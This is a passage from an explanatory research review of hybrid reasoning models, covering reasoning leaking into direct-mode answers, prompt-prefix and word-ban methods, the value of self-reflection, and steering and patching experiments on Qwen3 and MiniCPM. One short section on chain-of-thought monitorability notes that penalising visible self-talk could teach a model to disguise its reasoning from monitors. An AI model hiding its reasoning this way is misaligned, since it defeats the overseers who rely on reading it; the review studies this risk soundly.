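Compared with correctness-only training, PatternRL reduced failures by 13.08 points in the smaller model and 14.35 in the larger one, while accuracy changed by less than one point. About half of that reduction reversed failures that correctness-only training had added, so failures fell by only 6 to 7 points compared with the untrained models. In the smaller model, repetition fell the most, by 14 points, while leaked reasoning ended only 1.3 points below its starting level.

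Accuracy held up less well on ten other benchmarks of reasoning and document understanding, where PatternRL scored 1.87 points below correctness-only training for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.70 points below for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model lost nearly all of the 2.06 points that correctness-only training had added, and the larger one lost about a quarter of its gain. Wang and colleagues suspect that small models sometimes need the exploratory, self-correcting text to reach the right answer.

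Wang and colleagues report a single training run, and the training signal is close to the test. Seed-2.0-Pro, the judge that scores PatternEval, was also one of the three judges that labelled PatternRM's training examples. The models may have learned partly to avoid wording that this judge penalizes, so a lower failure rate could mean that they check themselves less or only that they word their checks differently. Wang and colleagues doubt that a light penalty at the end of training can remove the habit completely, and suggest also cleaning the data used in earlier stages.

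## Changing the prompt or the word choice without retraining

Developers can also change how a finished model answers without retraining it, by writing the first words of its response or blocking certain words as it writes. Experiments with these methods show how much of the reasoning depends on a particular opening or vocabulary.

### An almost empty think block

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a think block containing only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and let it continue from there. Zhang and colleagues later left out the sentence and just closed the tag. Unlike Qwen3, the DeepSeek model had not been trained to answer after an empty block.

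To compare the modes at equal length, Ma and colleagues stopped each response at a token limit and made the model give a final answer. On AMC 2023, a contest easier than AIME, direct mode scored 51.3 percent and thinking mode 28.9 percent at about 700 tokens. Thinking mode was ahead at around 3,500 tokens. The result at 700 tokens is less surprising given that a direct answer of that length is often complete, while a chain of thought that normally runs to thousands of tokens has barely started.

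With no token limit, direct mode used between a fifth and a half as many tokens as thinking mode. It matched thinking mode on two sets of formal proofs and scored lower on the other five benchmarks. The gap closed when the researchers sampled many answers and counted a question as solved if any of them was right. That helps in practice only when there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a proof checker. On MiniF2F, one of the two proof sets, repeated direct attempts solved 36.4 percent of the problems, compared with 34.8 percent for single thinking attempts, and used about a quarter as many tokens in total.

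The direct answers still contain reasoning, at least in the examples that Ma and colleagues print. One problem gives two equations, log<sub>x</sub>(y<sup>x</sup>) = 10 and log<sub>y</sub>(x<sup>4y</sup>) = 10, and asks for xy. The model wrote 6,099 tokens in thinking mode and 373 in direct mode. The direct answer applies the power rule to each equation, uses the fact that the two logarithms are reciprocals, and arrives at 25 without writing "wait". These steps are ordinary working rather than a residue of reasoning training. The two prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the think block. The direct prompt asked for an answer "without any thinking process", while the other asked for step-by-step reasoning.

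On the coding problems in LiveCodeBench, however, the nearly empty block did not shorten responses much on average. The printed coding example shrank from 3,326 tokens to 256, so other responses must have stayed long. The model may have resumed its reasoning outside the block, but average lengths alone can't confirm this.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* has clearer evidence from two other models with no training in direct mode, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. These are the results on AIME 2024:

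| Model | Thinking, accuracy (%) | Thinking, tokens | Direct, accuracy (%) | Direct, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3 | 14,142 | 46.7 | 7,980 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0 | 15,161 | 34.7 | 6,200 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3 | 12,720 | 25.3 | 2,511 |

QwQ and Phi-4 kept reasoning after the empty thinking block, and the 10,000-token cap on direct answers may have cut some of that reasoning short. Qwen3-32B, which had learned to treat an empty block as a signal to answer directly, wrote far less. It was the most accurate of the three in thinking mode and the least accurate in direct mode. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but this ranking suggests that much of QwQ's "direct" accuracy came from reasoning it wrote after the block instead of inside it.

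A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes three ways these models respond when told to skip thinking. Some responses go straight to the answer. Others start reasoning again and write a second closing tag, as the AutoThink model did on the coffee-shop problem, and others reason without a second tag. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) deliberately trains for some of this renewed reasoning, which other developers call leakage. A prefix suppresses the think block, and the model should answer easy questions briefly but recover its reasoning in the answer to hard ones.

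### One word can switch reasoning back on

In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), half of whom also worked on *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, looked for the part of the prompt that controls the mode. They began with attention, the weights a model gives earlier tokens when it computes the next one. For Qwen3-8B, they averaged these weights over all layers and attention heads (the units that compute them in parallel), then compared the result for each opening token with the average for the other prompt tokens.

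The word "Okay" at the start of the reasoning received 3.18 times the average attention in thinking mode, and the blank line after the closing think tag received 5.27 times the average in direct mode. Yang and colleagues conclude that "Okay" triggers reasoning and the blank line suppresses it. Attention alone is weak evidence for this, since models also attend heavily to some tokens that carry little information, and an average over every head doesn't show what any single head does. Intervening on individual heads is a more direct test.

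Their controlled prompts, which change only the opening of the model's response, are more convincing. The "wait" columns count reflection words over the whole evaluation. The AIME problems are from 2022 to 2024.

| Opening | MATH500 (%) | "Wait" | AIME (%) | "Wait" | GPQA (%) | "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty block | 83.2 | 2,082 | 21.3 | 447 | 37.5 | 459 |
| Think tag, "Okay" | 94.6 | 81,367 | 71.6 | 40,342 | 60.9 | 71,817 |
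| "Okay" with no tag | 94.1 | 80,272 | 72.7 | 40,407 | 59.3 | 71,914 |
| Made-up tag, "Okay" | 94.0 | 81,075 | 72.7 | 38,067 | 56.6 | 66,105 |
| Empty block, then "Okay" | 92.3 | 33,724 | 55.3 | 19,360 | 47.3 | 56,177 |

The model doesn't need the think tag to reason. With "Okay" and no tag, it reasons as much as in thinking mode and scores about as well. The last row is the most relevant to residues. The prompt has already closed the think block, but one extra word multiplies the reflection words by 16 on MATH500 and by 122 on GPQA. On GPQA, the model produces 78 percent as many reflection words as in thinking mode but gets only 42 percent of the gain in accuracy.

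The choice of word also matters. When Yang and colleagues replaced "Okay" with "We" after the empty block, Qwen3-8B scored 82.2 percent on MATH500 with 1,104 tokens, almost the same as in direct mode. In DASD-4B-Thinking, whose training traces begin with "We need", "We" drew the most attention, and adding it after an empty block raised accuracy from 82.4 to 88.8 percent. The trigger therefore seems to come from the training text. But "We" is also a normal way to begin a textbook solution. Testing "Alright" or "Hmm" on Qwen3-8B would show whether the effect requires "Okay" itself or only an opening that sounds like someone thinking aloud.

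The paper's broader claim, that trigger tokens matter more than the instruction to think or not, goes beyond what these prompts test. None of them combines a typed /no_think with an opening "Okay", which would be the natural test. The instruction and the trigger tokens are also not really competing influences in Qwen3, because training taught the model to respond to /no_think by writing the empty block.

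Unlike most of the evidence in this area, these results concern direct mode itself. They suggest that a residue might sometimes start when the model happens to begin a direct answer with a word that usually opens a chain of thought, then continues reasoning from there. Comparing the first words of direct answers with and without self-checking would test this.

### A setting between the two modes

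Yang and colleagues turned the conflicting signals into a method, Mid-Think. The prompt contains an empty think block followed by a new tag and "Okay", and the model reasons for a moderate length. These are results for Qwen3-14B on MATH500:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mode | 86.3 | 899 |
| Thinking cut off at 2,000 tokens | 89.6 | 2,673 |
| Thinking cut off at 5,000 tokens | 92.2 | 4,136 |
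| Instruction to be brief | 91.2 | 3,131 |
| Mid-Think | 92.1 | 2,589 |
| Thinking mode | 94.4 | 4,904 |

Mid-Think beats the fixed limits and the instruction, but it does not always beat a cut-off proportional to the length of each trace. Yang and colleagues tested such a cut-off by letting the model finish thinking, keeping the first 40 percent of the trace and asking for an answer, which gave 92.2 percent with 2,473 tokens. This saves nothing in practice, because the model has to write the whole trace first. On GPQA, Mid-Think does better than the proportional cut-off, scoring 53.9 percent with 1,763 tokens compared with 47.4 percent with 5,001. Mid-Think also works on models from the Phi and Llama families, though R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovers only about half of the gap between the modes on MATH500.

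The group then used Mid-Think as the prompt for reinforcement learning with GRPO and compared this with training in each ordinary mode. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on AIME.

| Trained in | Direct accuracy (%) | Direct tokens | Direct "wait" | Thinking accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.3 | 4,520 | 447 | 71.6 |
| Thinking mode | 19.3 | 7,624 | 9,423 | 69.8 |
| Direct mode | 62.9 | 13,591 | 11,936 | 72.0 |
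| Mid-Think | 27.6 | 7,114 | 6,055 | 72.4 |

The abstract reports an improvement from 69.8 to 72.4 percent in thinking mode, but 69.8 is the score of the model trained in thinking mode. The gain over the model before any of this training is 0.8 points. Training time fell from 54 hours to 46.

The second row shows strong contamination. Training used only thinking mode, yet reflection words in direct mode rose 21-fold and accuracy there fell slightly. The effect was inconsistent, since in Qwen3-4B the same training raised the count on AIME only from 542 to 917 and lowered it on GPQA. Mid-Think training also contaminated direct mode, although Yang and colleagues describe that mode as largely preserved. The count rose more than 13-fold in the larger model and about 21-fold in the smaller one.

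### Blocking the reflection words

NoWait, the method in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, forbids words such as "Wait" while the model generates text. To choose each next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. NoWait replaces the scores of the forbidden tokens with a large negative number, so the model almost never picks them.

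To build the list, the researchers ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and collected frequent words from its reasoning. These included "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", as well as "but", "however", "now" and "any". They banned every token that contained one of these strings, then removed obvious mistakes from the ban list by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". The ban therefore affects much more than self-checking, because a model that can't write "but" or "however" also loses the usual ways to state an exception.

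All the tests were in thinking mode. Each cell shows the result without the ban, then with it.

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3 → 71.3 | 14,142 → 11,907 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0 → 69.3 | 15,161 → 11,185 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3 → 83.3 | 12,720 → 10,732 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 14,987 → 12,930 |

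Across these tests and AMC 2023, the ban shortened responses by 13 to 31 percent. The abstract's range of 27 to 51 percent also includes questions about images and videos. The accuracy changes on AIME are too small to interpret. Each contest year has 30 problems, so over five runs a change of 2 percentage points is three answers out of 150. Some of the gains may also come from the scoring, which counted a response as wrong if it was still reasoning at 32,768 tokens. Shorter responses reach that limit less often.

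The smaller, distilled Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, did worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers argue that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they imitated, while models trained by reinforcement learning do not. Size is an equally good explanation, since the only Qwen3 model that avoided such losses was also the largest. Most experiments on residues use the models that lost the most.

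Nobody has shown that banning reflection words would help direct mode. Most of Qwen3-8B's direct answers on MATH500 contain no such words, so a ban would do little to shorten them. It might do more after direct-mode reinforcement learning, which makes reflection words far more common.

### Does the reasoning go with the words?

The NoWait paper gives two examples that support opposite conclusions. In the first, Qwen3-32B solves a problem from AMC 2023. Without the ban, it works through essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it no longer uses the vocabulary of self-checking, but it still notices that one root does not fit, discards it, and checks the solution in both original equations.

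The other example is a question about a video of a pendulum. The model writes 2,119 tokens about the physics and the answer options without the ban, and 445 tokens with it. The printed parts of the shorter response describe the woman in the video and her gestures, praise the demonstration as "well-structured", and then choose the same option, D, without arguing for it. This looks more like a loss of reasoning, with an answer that happened not to change, than the more straightforward reasoning the researchers present it as.

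Both examples would count as successes if they were measured only by the number of reflection words. Testing the ban on direct answers would therefore also require a judge model and problems where checking is known to help.

### How often reflection changes the answer

Losing self-checking does little harm if it rarely changes the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often it does in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every line in which a response proposed an answer, and people judged 94 percent of a sample of these marks correct. They counted everything after the first proposed answer as reflection.

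More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, right or wrong. Usually, under 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

In the logarithm problem from Ma and colleagues, for example, the model in thinking mode finds early on that xy is 25 and writes "is it that simple?". It then tries x = y = 5, which fails, narrows an intermediate variable down to about 6.524 by trial and error, and returns to 25. Checking can even mislead the model. On a coding problem about putting three letters in order with one swap, the same model proposes counting the letters that are out of place, miscounts them for "cba", and abandons the idea. In direct mode, it uses that idea and writes a correct program.

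These figures understate the value of self-checking in two ways. Most first answers are right, so most checks have nothing to correct. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first and 83 after reflection, only 3 answers improved, but that is 15 percent of its mistakes. The definition also leaves out checks made before the first proposed answer, such as a "wait" that catches a sign error halfway through a derivation, and these may be the most useful kind.

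When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first proposed answer, it used 29.9 percent fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. When they added a second small model to predict from the question alone whether more reflection would help, accuracy fell by 2.9 points instead of 3.8, and token use fell by 24.5 percent.

This is only an analogy for direct mode, where a response usually ends soon after its first answer and any self-checking tends to come earlier. Kang and colleagues' training experiment is more relevant. They fine-tuned two models on traces cut off at different points, from the first proposed answer to the sixth, with the same number of training tokens each time. Models trained on traces with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. There was no clear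 difference when reflection had corrected a mistake in a larger share of the traces.

Training on reflection can thus improve a model's answers even before it reflects. The same effect could explain part of the accuracy that direct mode gained from thinking data in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. If so, developers could remove visible self-checking from direct answers and keep some of the accuracy gain. This is a guess, because Kang and colleagues' models had no direct mode.

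### Reasoning that does not appear in the text

A model may also reason in the computation behind each token, without writing the steps down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A short, clean direct answer from a strong model therefore doesn't prove that the model did little reasoning, and a better-pretrained model may need fewer written steps.

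OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and outputs, so unwritten reasoning matters for safety. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in training could make this monitoring less reliable.

NoWait does not change the model's weights, so the model cannot learn to disguise its self-talk, although it can still express a check in other words. A training penalty on visible self-talk, as in PatternRL, could teach the model to disguise it.

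## Experiments inside the network: do the two modes share representations?

A model could learn to write direct answers that resemble its thinking mode, full of "wait", without using anything from that mode. Researchers can test whether the two modes are connected by changing the network's internal state while it writes and measuring how its answers change. Two groups did this in autumn 2026 with hybrid models they had trained further in direct mode.

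### Activations, steering and patching

A language model processes each token in a series of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B). Between layers, the model's state at a token is a list of numbers called activations (4,096 in Qwen3-8B). Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Activations differ from token to token, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

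Activations are numbers, so researchers can average and subtract them. Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (2, 1) in direct mode and (5, 1) in thinking mode. The difference, (3, 0), is a direction that leads from direct mode to thinking mode. Steering multiplies this direction by a number, the dose, and adds the result to the activations while the model writes. A dose of 1 would change a token's activations from (2, 4) to (5, 4), and a dose of 0.5 would change them to (3.5, 4). Counter-steering subtracts the direction instead.

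Patching copies activations from one model into another. At a given token, a trained version of the tiny model might have activations (4, 6) where the original has (2, 1). Copying only the first number from the original into the trained model gives (2, 6). If the trained model then loses its improvement, the improvement depended on that number.

### Computing the think direction

Liu and Honavar studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, another hybrid. Each model answered 120 contest problems 16 times in each mode. The researchers averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens that the model wrote, and subtracted one average from the other:

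$$v=\bar h_{\text{thinking}}-\bar h_{\text{direct}}$$

This is the think direction, and it hardly depends on the choice of problems. Recomputing it from 120 other problems gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.945 to the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) had earlier extracted a comparable direction between slow and fast reasoning to control how a model reasons.

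Liu and Honavar then trained the models in direct mode with GRPO, with SFT on long reasoning traces, or with self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the original model guides the model being trained. After 500 steps of GRPO, Qwen3-8B's average direct-mode activations had moved 66 percent of the original distance between the modes. Its thinking-mode average moved only 10 percent, so most of the movement was direct mode approaching thinking mode.

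The table shows the best GRPO version of each model. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the model's drift and its think direction.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Reasoning words per 1,000 tokens | Alignment of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.178 → 0.472 | 3.1 → 11.9 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.160 → 0.445 | 3.2 → 10.7 | 0.93 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 0.180 → 0.436 | 3.8 → 7.3 | 0.68 |

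(The word list includes "since", "note" and other words that MiniCPM favours when it reasons, so these counts are higher than those from lists of reflection words alone.)

At similar accuracy, SFT moved the Qwen models about twice as far toward thinking mode as GRPO did. This is unsurprising because this SFT trained the models to give long reasoning traces as direct answers. On MiniCPM, SFT and self-distillation mostly lowered accuracy and usually moved the model away from thinking mode. Liu and Honavar attribute this to a mismatch in style. The training traces, like Qwen's own thinking, are full of "wait" and "perhaps", while MiniCPM's reasoning uses words like "since" and "suppose". The think direction therefore seems to reflect how a model reasons as well as whether it is reasoning.

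To check whether the drift was just a general improvement in how the models write solutions, Liu and Honavar computed a reference direction from direct mode to the clean solution a model writes after it finishes thinking. Drift along this direction was close to zero when averaged over all the trained versions, so training had moved the models toward exploratory reasoning specifically.

### Steering the untrained model

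If drift toward thinking mode makes direct answers more accurate, pushing an untrained model the same way should also help. Liu and Honavar added the think direction at every token that the model wrote in direct mode, without changing any weights. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Model and mode | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reasoning words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct | 0.178 | 4,268 | 3.1 |
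| Steered, dose 0.5 | 0.231 | 4,940 | 5.6 |
| Steered, dose 1 | 0.335 | 6,850 | 10.3 |
| Steered, dose 1.5 | 0.435 | 10,773 | 15.3 |
| Steered, dose 2 | 0.451 | 14,587 | 17.8 |
| Trained with GRPO, direct | 0.472 | 9,293 | 11.9 |
| Untrained, thinking | 0.557 | 17,782 | 18.3 |

Across the three models, the best dose recovered 92 to 110 percent of the best trained version's accuracy gain. Steering along the reference direction did not recover this gain. At a dose of 1, it halved the length of Qwen3-8B's answers and lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.159. The model's solutions were tidier but lacked the exploration that would have made them right more often.

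The figure of 92 to 110 percent needs qualifying, because the Qwen models reached it only at a dose of 2, about three times as far as GRPO had moved Qwen3-8B. Liu and Honavar estimated that steering the untrained model only as far as training had moved it would produce a gain of 0.095, or 32 percent of what GRPO achieved. The same calculation gives 28 to 73 percent for the nine trained versions behind their main result. The larger doses do show that one direction can switch on most of thinking mode in a model whose prompt calls for a direct answer.

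For each point of accuracy gained, steering also produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reasoning words as training did. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their steering test on Qwen3-8B. At a dose of 0.5, the steered model used as many reflection words as their trained model, about 12 per answer, but its accuracy was 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the trained model. So training probably does more than move the model along the steering direction.

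Steering along the same direction could still improve the model after GRPO training. When Liu and Honavar steered the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B by a further dose of 1, its accuracy rose from 0.472 to 0.553, almost exactly the original model's accuracy in thinking mode.

### Counter-steering and the leakage ratio

Steering an untrained model shows the effect of the think direction, but a trained model might have improved for another reason. Liu and Honavar therefore subtracted the drift that training had added along the think direction in each trained model. This returned the model's average position along that direction to its value before training, without changing the trained weights.

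The leakage ratio is the accuracy lost in this way, divided by the total gain from training:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{accuracy after training}-\text{accuracy when counter-steered}}{\text{accuracy after training}-\text{accuracy before training}}$$

For Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of GRPO, counter-steering lowered accuracy from 0.472 to 0.349, and the model had started at 0.178:

$$\lambda=\frac{0.472-0.349}{0.472-0.178}=\frac{0.123}{0.294}=0.42$$

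About 42 percent of the gain therefore depended on the drift. The other 58 percent survived. The table gives this result and four more.

| Trained model | Before training | After training | Counter-steered | Leakage ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 0.178 | 0.472 | 0.349 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 0.178 | 0.417 | 0.267 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.210 | 79 |
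| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.160 | 0.445 | 0.312 | 47 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, GRPO | 0.180 | 0.436 | 0.304 | 52 |

Across nine trained versions, the ratio ranged from 42 to 79 percent. A high ratio can reflect a small gain rather than a lot of leakage. On Qwen3-8B, the self-distillation and GRPO versions each lost about 12 points when counter-steered, but the self-distillation version had gained only half as much as the GRPO version.

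Liu and Honavar tested fifteen trained versions and computed the range from the nine that gained at least 12 points and drifted clearly toward thinking mode. None of the other six gained more than 4 points, so the selection did not leave out any model that improved substantially without drifting.

### Does counter-steering just damage the model?

Interfering with a network's activations can make it worse at everything, and a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. As a control, Liu and Honavar repeated counter-steering along the reference direction and along random directions, and accuracy barely changed. This control is weak for the Qwen models, because Liu and Honavar subtracted only as much as the model had drifted along each direction, which was almost nothing. For Qwen3-8B, the drift along the reference direction had a length of 0.07, compared with 10.52 for the total drift.

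MiniCPM provides a real test because its drift along the reference direction was about half as large as its drift along the think direction. Removing the drift along the reference direction left accuracy at 0.451, slightly above the trained model's 0.436, while removing the drift along the think direction lowered it to 0.304. Two versions of MiniCPM that had drifted away from thinking mode each gained 1.7 points of accuracy when the researchers reversed their drift, whereas general damage would have made them less accurate. A random direction with the same dose as the think direction would be a cleaner control, but the researchers did not test one on any of the three models.

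Counter-steering did some damage by making models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves. In the self-distilled Qwen3-8B, the share of such answers rose from 5 to 28 percent. Repetition is not the main cause of the accuracy loss overall, because 91 percent of the loss remains on average when only answers that ended normally are counted. But the 79 percent at the top of the range comes from the self-distilled Qwen3-8B, and because its repetition rose so much, I would trust that figure less than the GRPO figures of around 50 percent.

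The ratio also depends on the technique. Liu and Honavar tried a stricter method that fixed every token at the original average along the think direction, instead of shifting all tokens by the same amount. It lowered accuracy by an average of 6.4 points across the fifteen versions, compared with 7.8 for the uniform shift.

### Exaggerating what training did to the weights

Zhu and colleagues began with the weights. Training in direct mode had changed Qwen3-8B's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0+\Delta W$. They multiplied the change by a factor $c$, without any more training, and tested $W_0+c\,\Delta W$ in direct mode. If training had moved the model toward thinking mode, exaggerating the change should move it further. These are the results for the change after 67 training steps:

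| Factor $c$ | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Answers with a closing think tag (%) | Answers finished within 32,768 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 7,700 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 10,500 | 6 | 97 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 19 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 51 | 82 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 28,400 | 41 | 34 |

The most striking result is that the exaggerated models wrote a closing think tag in their direct answers, although the prompt had already closed the think block and they had not opened another. The original model never did this in 1,260 direct answers, and the reward did not encourage it. The exaggerated models wrote the tag once per answer, typically 91 percent of the way through, compared with 92 percent in thinking mode. The text after the tag usually began with the same words as the final solutions in thinking mode. Learning to write longer direct answers would not by itself explain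 this pattern.

In an earlier snapshot, taken after 15 training steps, accuracy was 0.19, about the same as before training. Multiplying by seven the change those steps had made to the model raised accuracy to 0.68. The change probably pointed toward an ability the model already had, since 15 steps are unlikely to have taught it so much new mathematics without any visible benefit.

No factor raised accuracy above 0.74, the original model's score in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues see this as further evidence that training re-activates thinking mode, but the token limit may partly explain the ceiling. At a factor of 3, 18 percent of answers were unfinished and counted as wrong. These models also differ greatly from any that training produced, and the researchers chose the factors using the same 90 problems for which they report results.

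### Patching eight dimensions

Zhu and colleagues studied the trained model by swapping part of its activations with those of the original model. To find the part that separates the two modes, they first took direct answers that the original model had written to 128 training questions. They ran each answer through the model twice, once after a thinking prompt and once after a direct prompt. The answer was identical in both passes, so any difference in the activations came from the prompt.

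The average difference gave them one direction, and they added the seven directions that captured most of the remaining variation. Together these form an eight-dimensional subspace, a small slice of the 4,096 dimensions. While the trained model wrote an answer, the original model processed the same tokens. At every layer but the last, the researchers replaced the trained model's activations within the slice with the original's:

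$$h_{\text{trained}}\leftarrow h_{\text{trained}}+QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{original}}-h_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $QQ^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies within the eight dimensions. Everything outside them stays as training left it.

Training raised the model's accuracy from 0.189 to 0.411. The patch lowered the trained model's accuracy to 0.244, removing 75 percent of the gain. It also shortened the trained model's answers from 7,000 tokens to 4,200 and reduced reflection words from 13.0 to 3.9 per answer.

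The researchers also patched in reverse, giving the original model the trained model's activations. They used other subspaces as controls, including the eight directions along which direct-mode activations vary most and a set of eight random directions.

| Patched part | Trained model's accuracy | Gain removed (%) | Original model's accuracy | Gain transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.411 | – | 0.189 | – |
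| Eight think dimensions | 0.244 | 75 | 0.300 | 50 |
| Eight high-variance dimensions | 0.361 | 22 | 0.244 | 25 |
| Eight random dimensions | 0.417 | −3 | 0.211 | 10 |
| Think direction only | 0.361 | 22 | – | – |

The controls are better than those for counter-steering because each has the same number of dimensions as the think subspace. Zhu and colleagues also chose the number of dimensions, the layers and the main comparison before they saw any AIME results, so they could not have chosen them to make the effect look larger.

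The test was small, with two answers to each of 90 problems. Out of 180 answers, the original model got 34 right, the trained model 74 and the patched model 44. The eight-dimensional patch therefore reduced the number of right answers by 30, well beyond chance. Using the single direction reduced it by 9, about one standard error, so the 22 percent figure is very uncertain.

### The heads that attend to the empty think block

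Information from the empty think block can reach the answer only through attention. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, and Zhu and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention that goes to the block's four tokens. The share was below 1 percent for about 90 percent of the heads, and 10 percent or more for only seven.

They then removed this attention in selected heads of the original model, without changing the prompt. Removing it in the 5 percent of heads that attended most to the block (58 heads) moved the model's activations 78 percent of the way toward thinking mode, while removing it in the same number of random heads moved them 3 percent. The results for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B were similar, at 88 and 66 percent. A small group of heads is therefore mostly responsible for keeping the model in direct mode.

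Some of the same heads contribute to the change caused by reinforcement learning. The researchers replaced the outputs of individual heads in the original Qwen3-8B, one at a time, with those of the same heads in the trained model. Replacing the output of one head in layer 18 reproduced 44 percent of the trained model's shift toward thinking mode. That head gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block. The three heads with the largest effects were all among the 5 percent that attended most to the block, in all three models. This may mean that training weakened the signal to answer directly.

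In these experiments the models processed existing text and generated none, so the results concern activations, not accuracy. The effects of single heads also don't sum to 100 percent of the shift; in Qwen3-8B they sum to about 250 percent. To connect these heads to the accuracy gain, someone would have to restore their original outputs in the trained model and have it answer questions.

Deleting the part of the weight change that writes to the think subspace is not enough to remove the shift. When Zhu and colleagues tried this, accuracy stayed about the same (0.435 compared with 0.431). More than 99 percent of the shift came from the original weights acting on slightly different inputs. Small changes spread through the whole network, as they would after almost any light fine-tuning.

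### Why one direction explains half the gain in one study and a fifth in the other

GRPO-trained models lost 42 to 52 percent of their gain when Liu and Honavar removed one direction, but only 22 percent when Zhu and colleagues did. The two groups mean different things by "think direction". Liu and Honavar compared the long traces of thinking mode with the shorter answers of direct mode, so their direction includes whatever distinguishes those texts, such as vocabulary, hesitation and how far into a problem the model tends to be. Zhu and colleagues compared the same text under two prompts, which isolates the effect of the prompt but leaves out much of what happens when a model explores a problem.

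The interventions also differ. Counter-steering shifts every token by the same amount at one layer, while patching gives each token the value it would have in the original model, at 35 layers. Liu and Honavar's stricter technique, which also controlled each token's position, reduced accuracy less than a uniform shift did, so part of the gap may come from the method. Their models also trained for longer, and their test used 1,920 answers per model instead of 180.

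The share of the gain due to leakage therefore depends on how researchers define and remove the leakage. The difference does not mean that Zhu and colleagues found less of it, since with eight dimensions they removed 75 percent of the gain, more than Liu and Honavar did for any GRPO-trained model. Patching Liu and Honavar's direction with Zhu and colleagues' method, on the same trained model, would show how much of the difference comes from the direction itself.

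### Can a patch create the effect it seems to reveal?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching can mislead. Suppose one part of a network varies with the property under study but doesn't affect the output, and another part could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Patching along a direction that combines the two uses the variation in the first part to change the second. The output then changes as if the researcher had found the network's mechanism, although the network never uses that route on its own.

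It is a warning sign when a small patch has a larger effect than replacing the entire state at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction in a component reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole component had little effect. It also notes other researchers' reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

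Neither of the think-direction studies shows this sign. Replacing the trained model's entire state at 35 layers would nearly turn it back into the original and remove almost all of the gain, so 75 percent for eight dimensions is not suspiciously large. When Liu and Honavar subtracted the whole average drift at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to 0.325, compared with 0.349 when they subtracted only the part along the think direction. Both groups computed their directions from averages and variation in activations rather than searching for directions that changed the answers, which makes an artificial effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. The result from scaled weights supports the same conclusion and involves no patching.

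### What the rest of the gain might be

Liu and Honavar warn against treating the surviving part of the gain as new skill in direct mode. In Zhu and colleagues' results, removing one direction eliminated 22 percent of the gain and removing eight eliminated 75 percent, so what is left after removing one direction can still contain a lot of leakage.

Training can also improve direct answers without drawing on thinking mode or teaching the model new mathematics. GRPO reduced the share of MiniCPM's direct answers that got stuck in repetition from 32 percent to under 2 percent. A model that stops repeating itself will finish more problems correctly, even if it has learned nothing about solving them. Training may also make existing reasoning more efficient. Liu and Honavar limited responses to 8,192 tokens during GRPO, a limit that rewards reaching the answer sooner, and the trained Qwen3-8B wrote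 about half as many tokens as it did in thinking mode before training.

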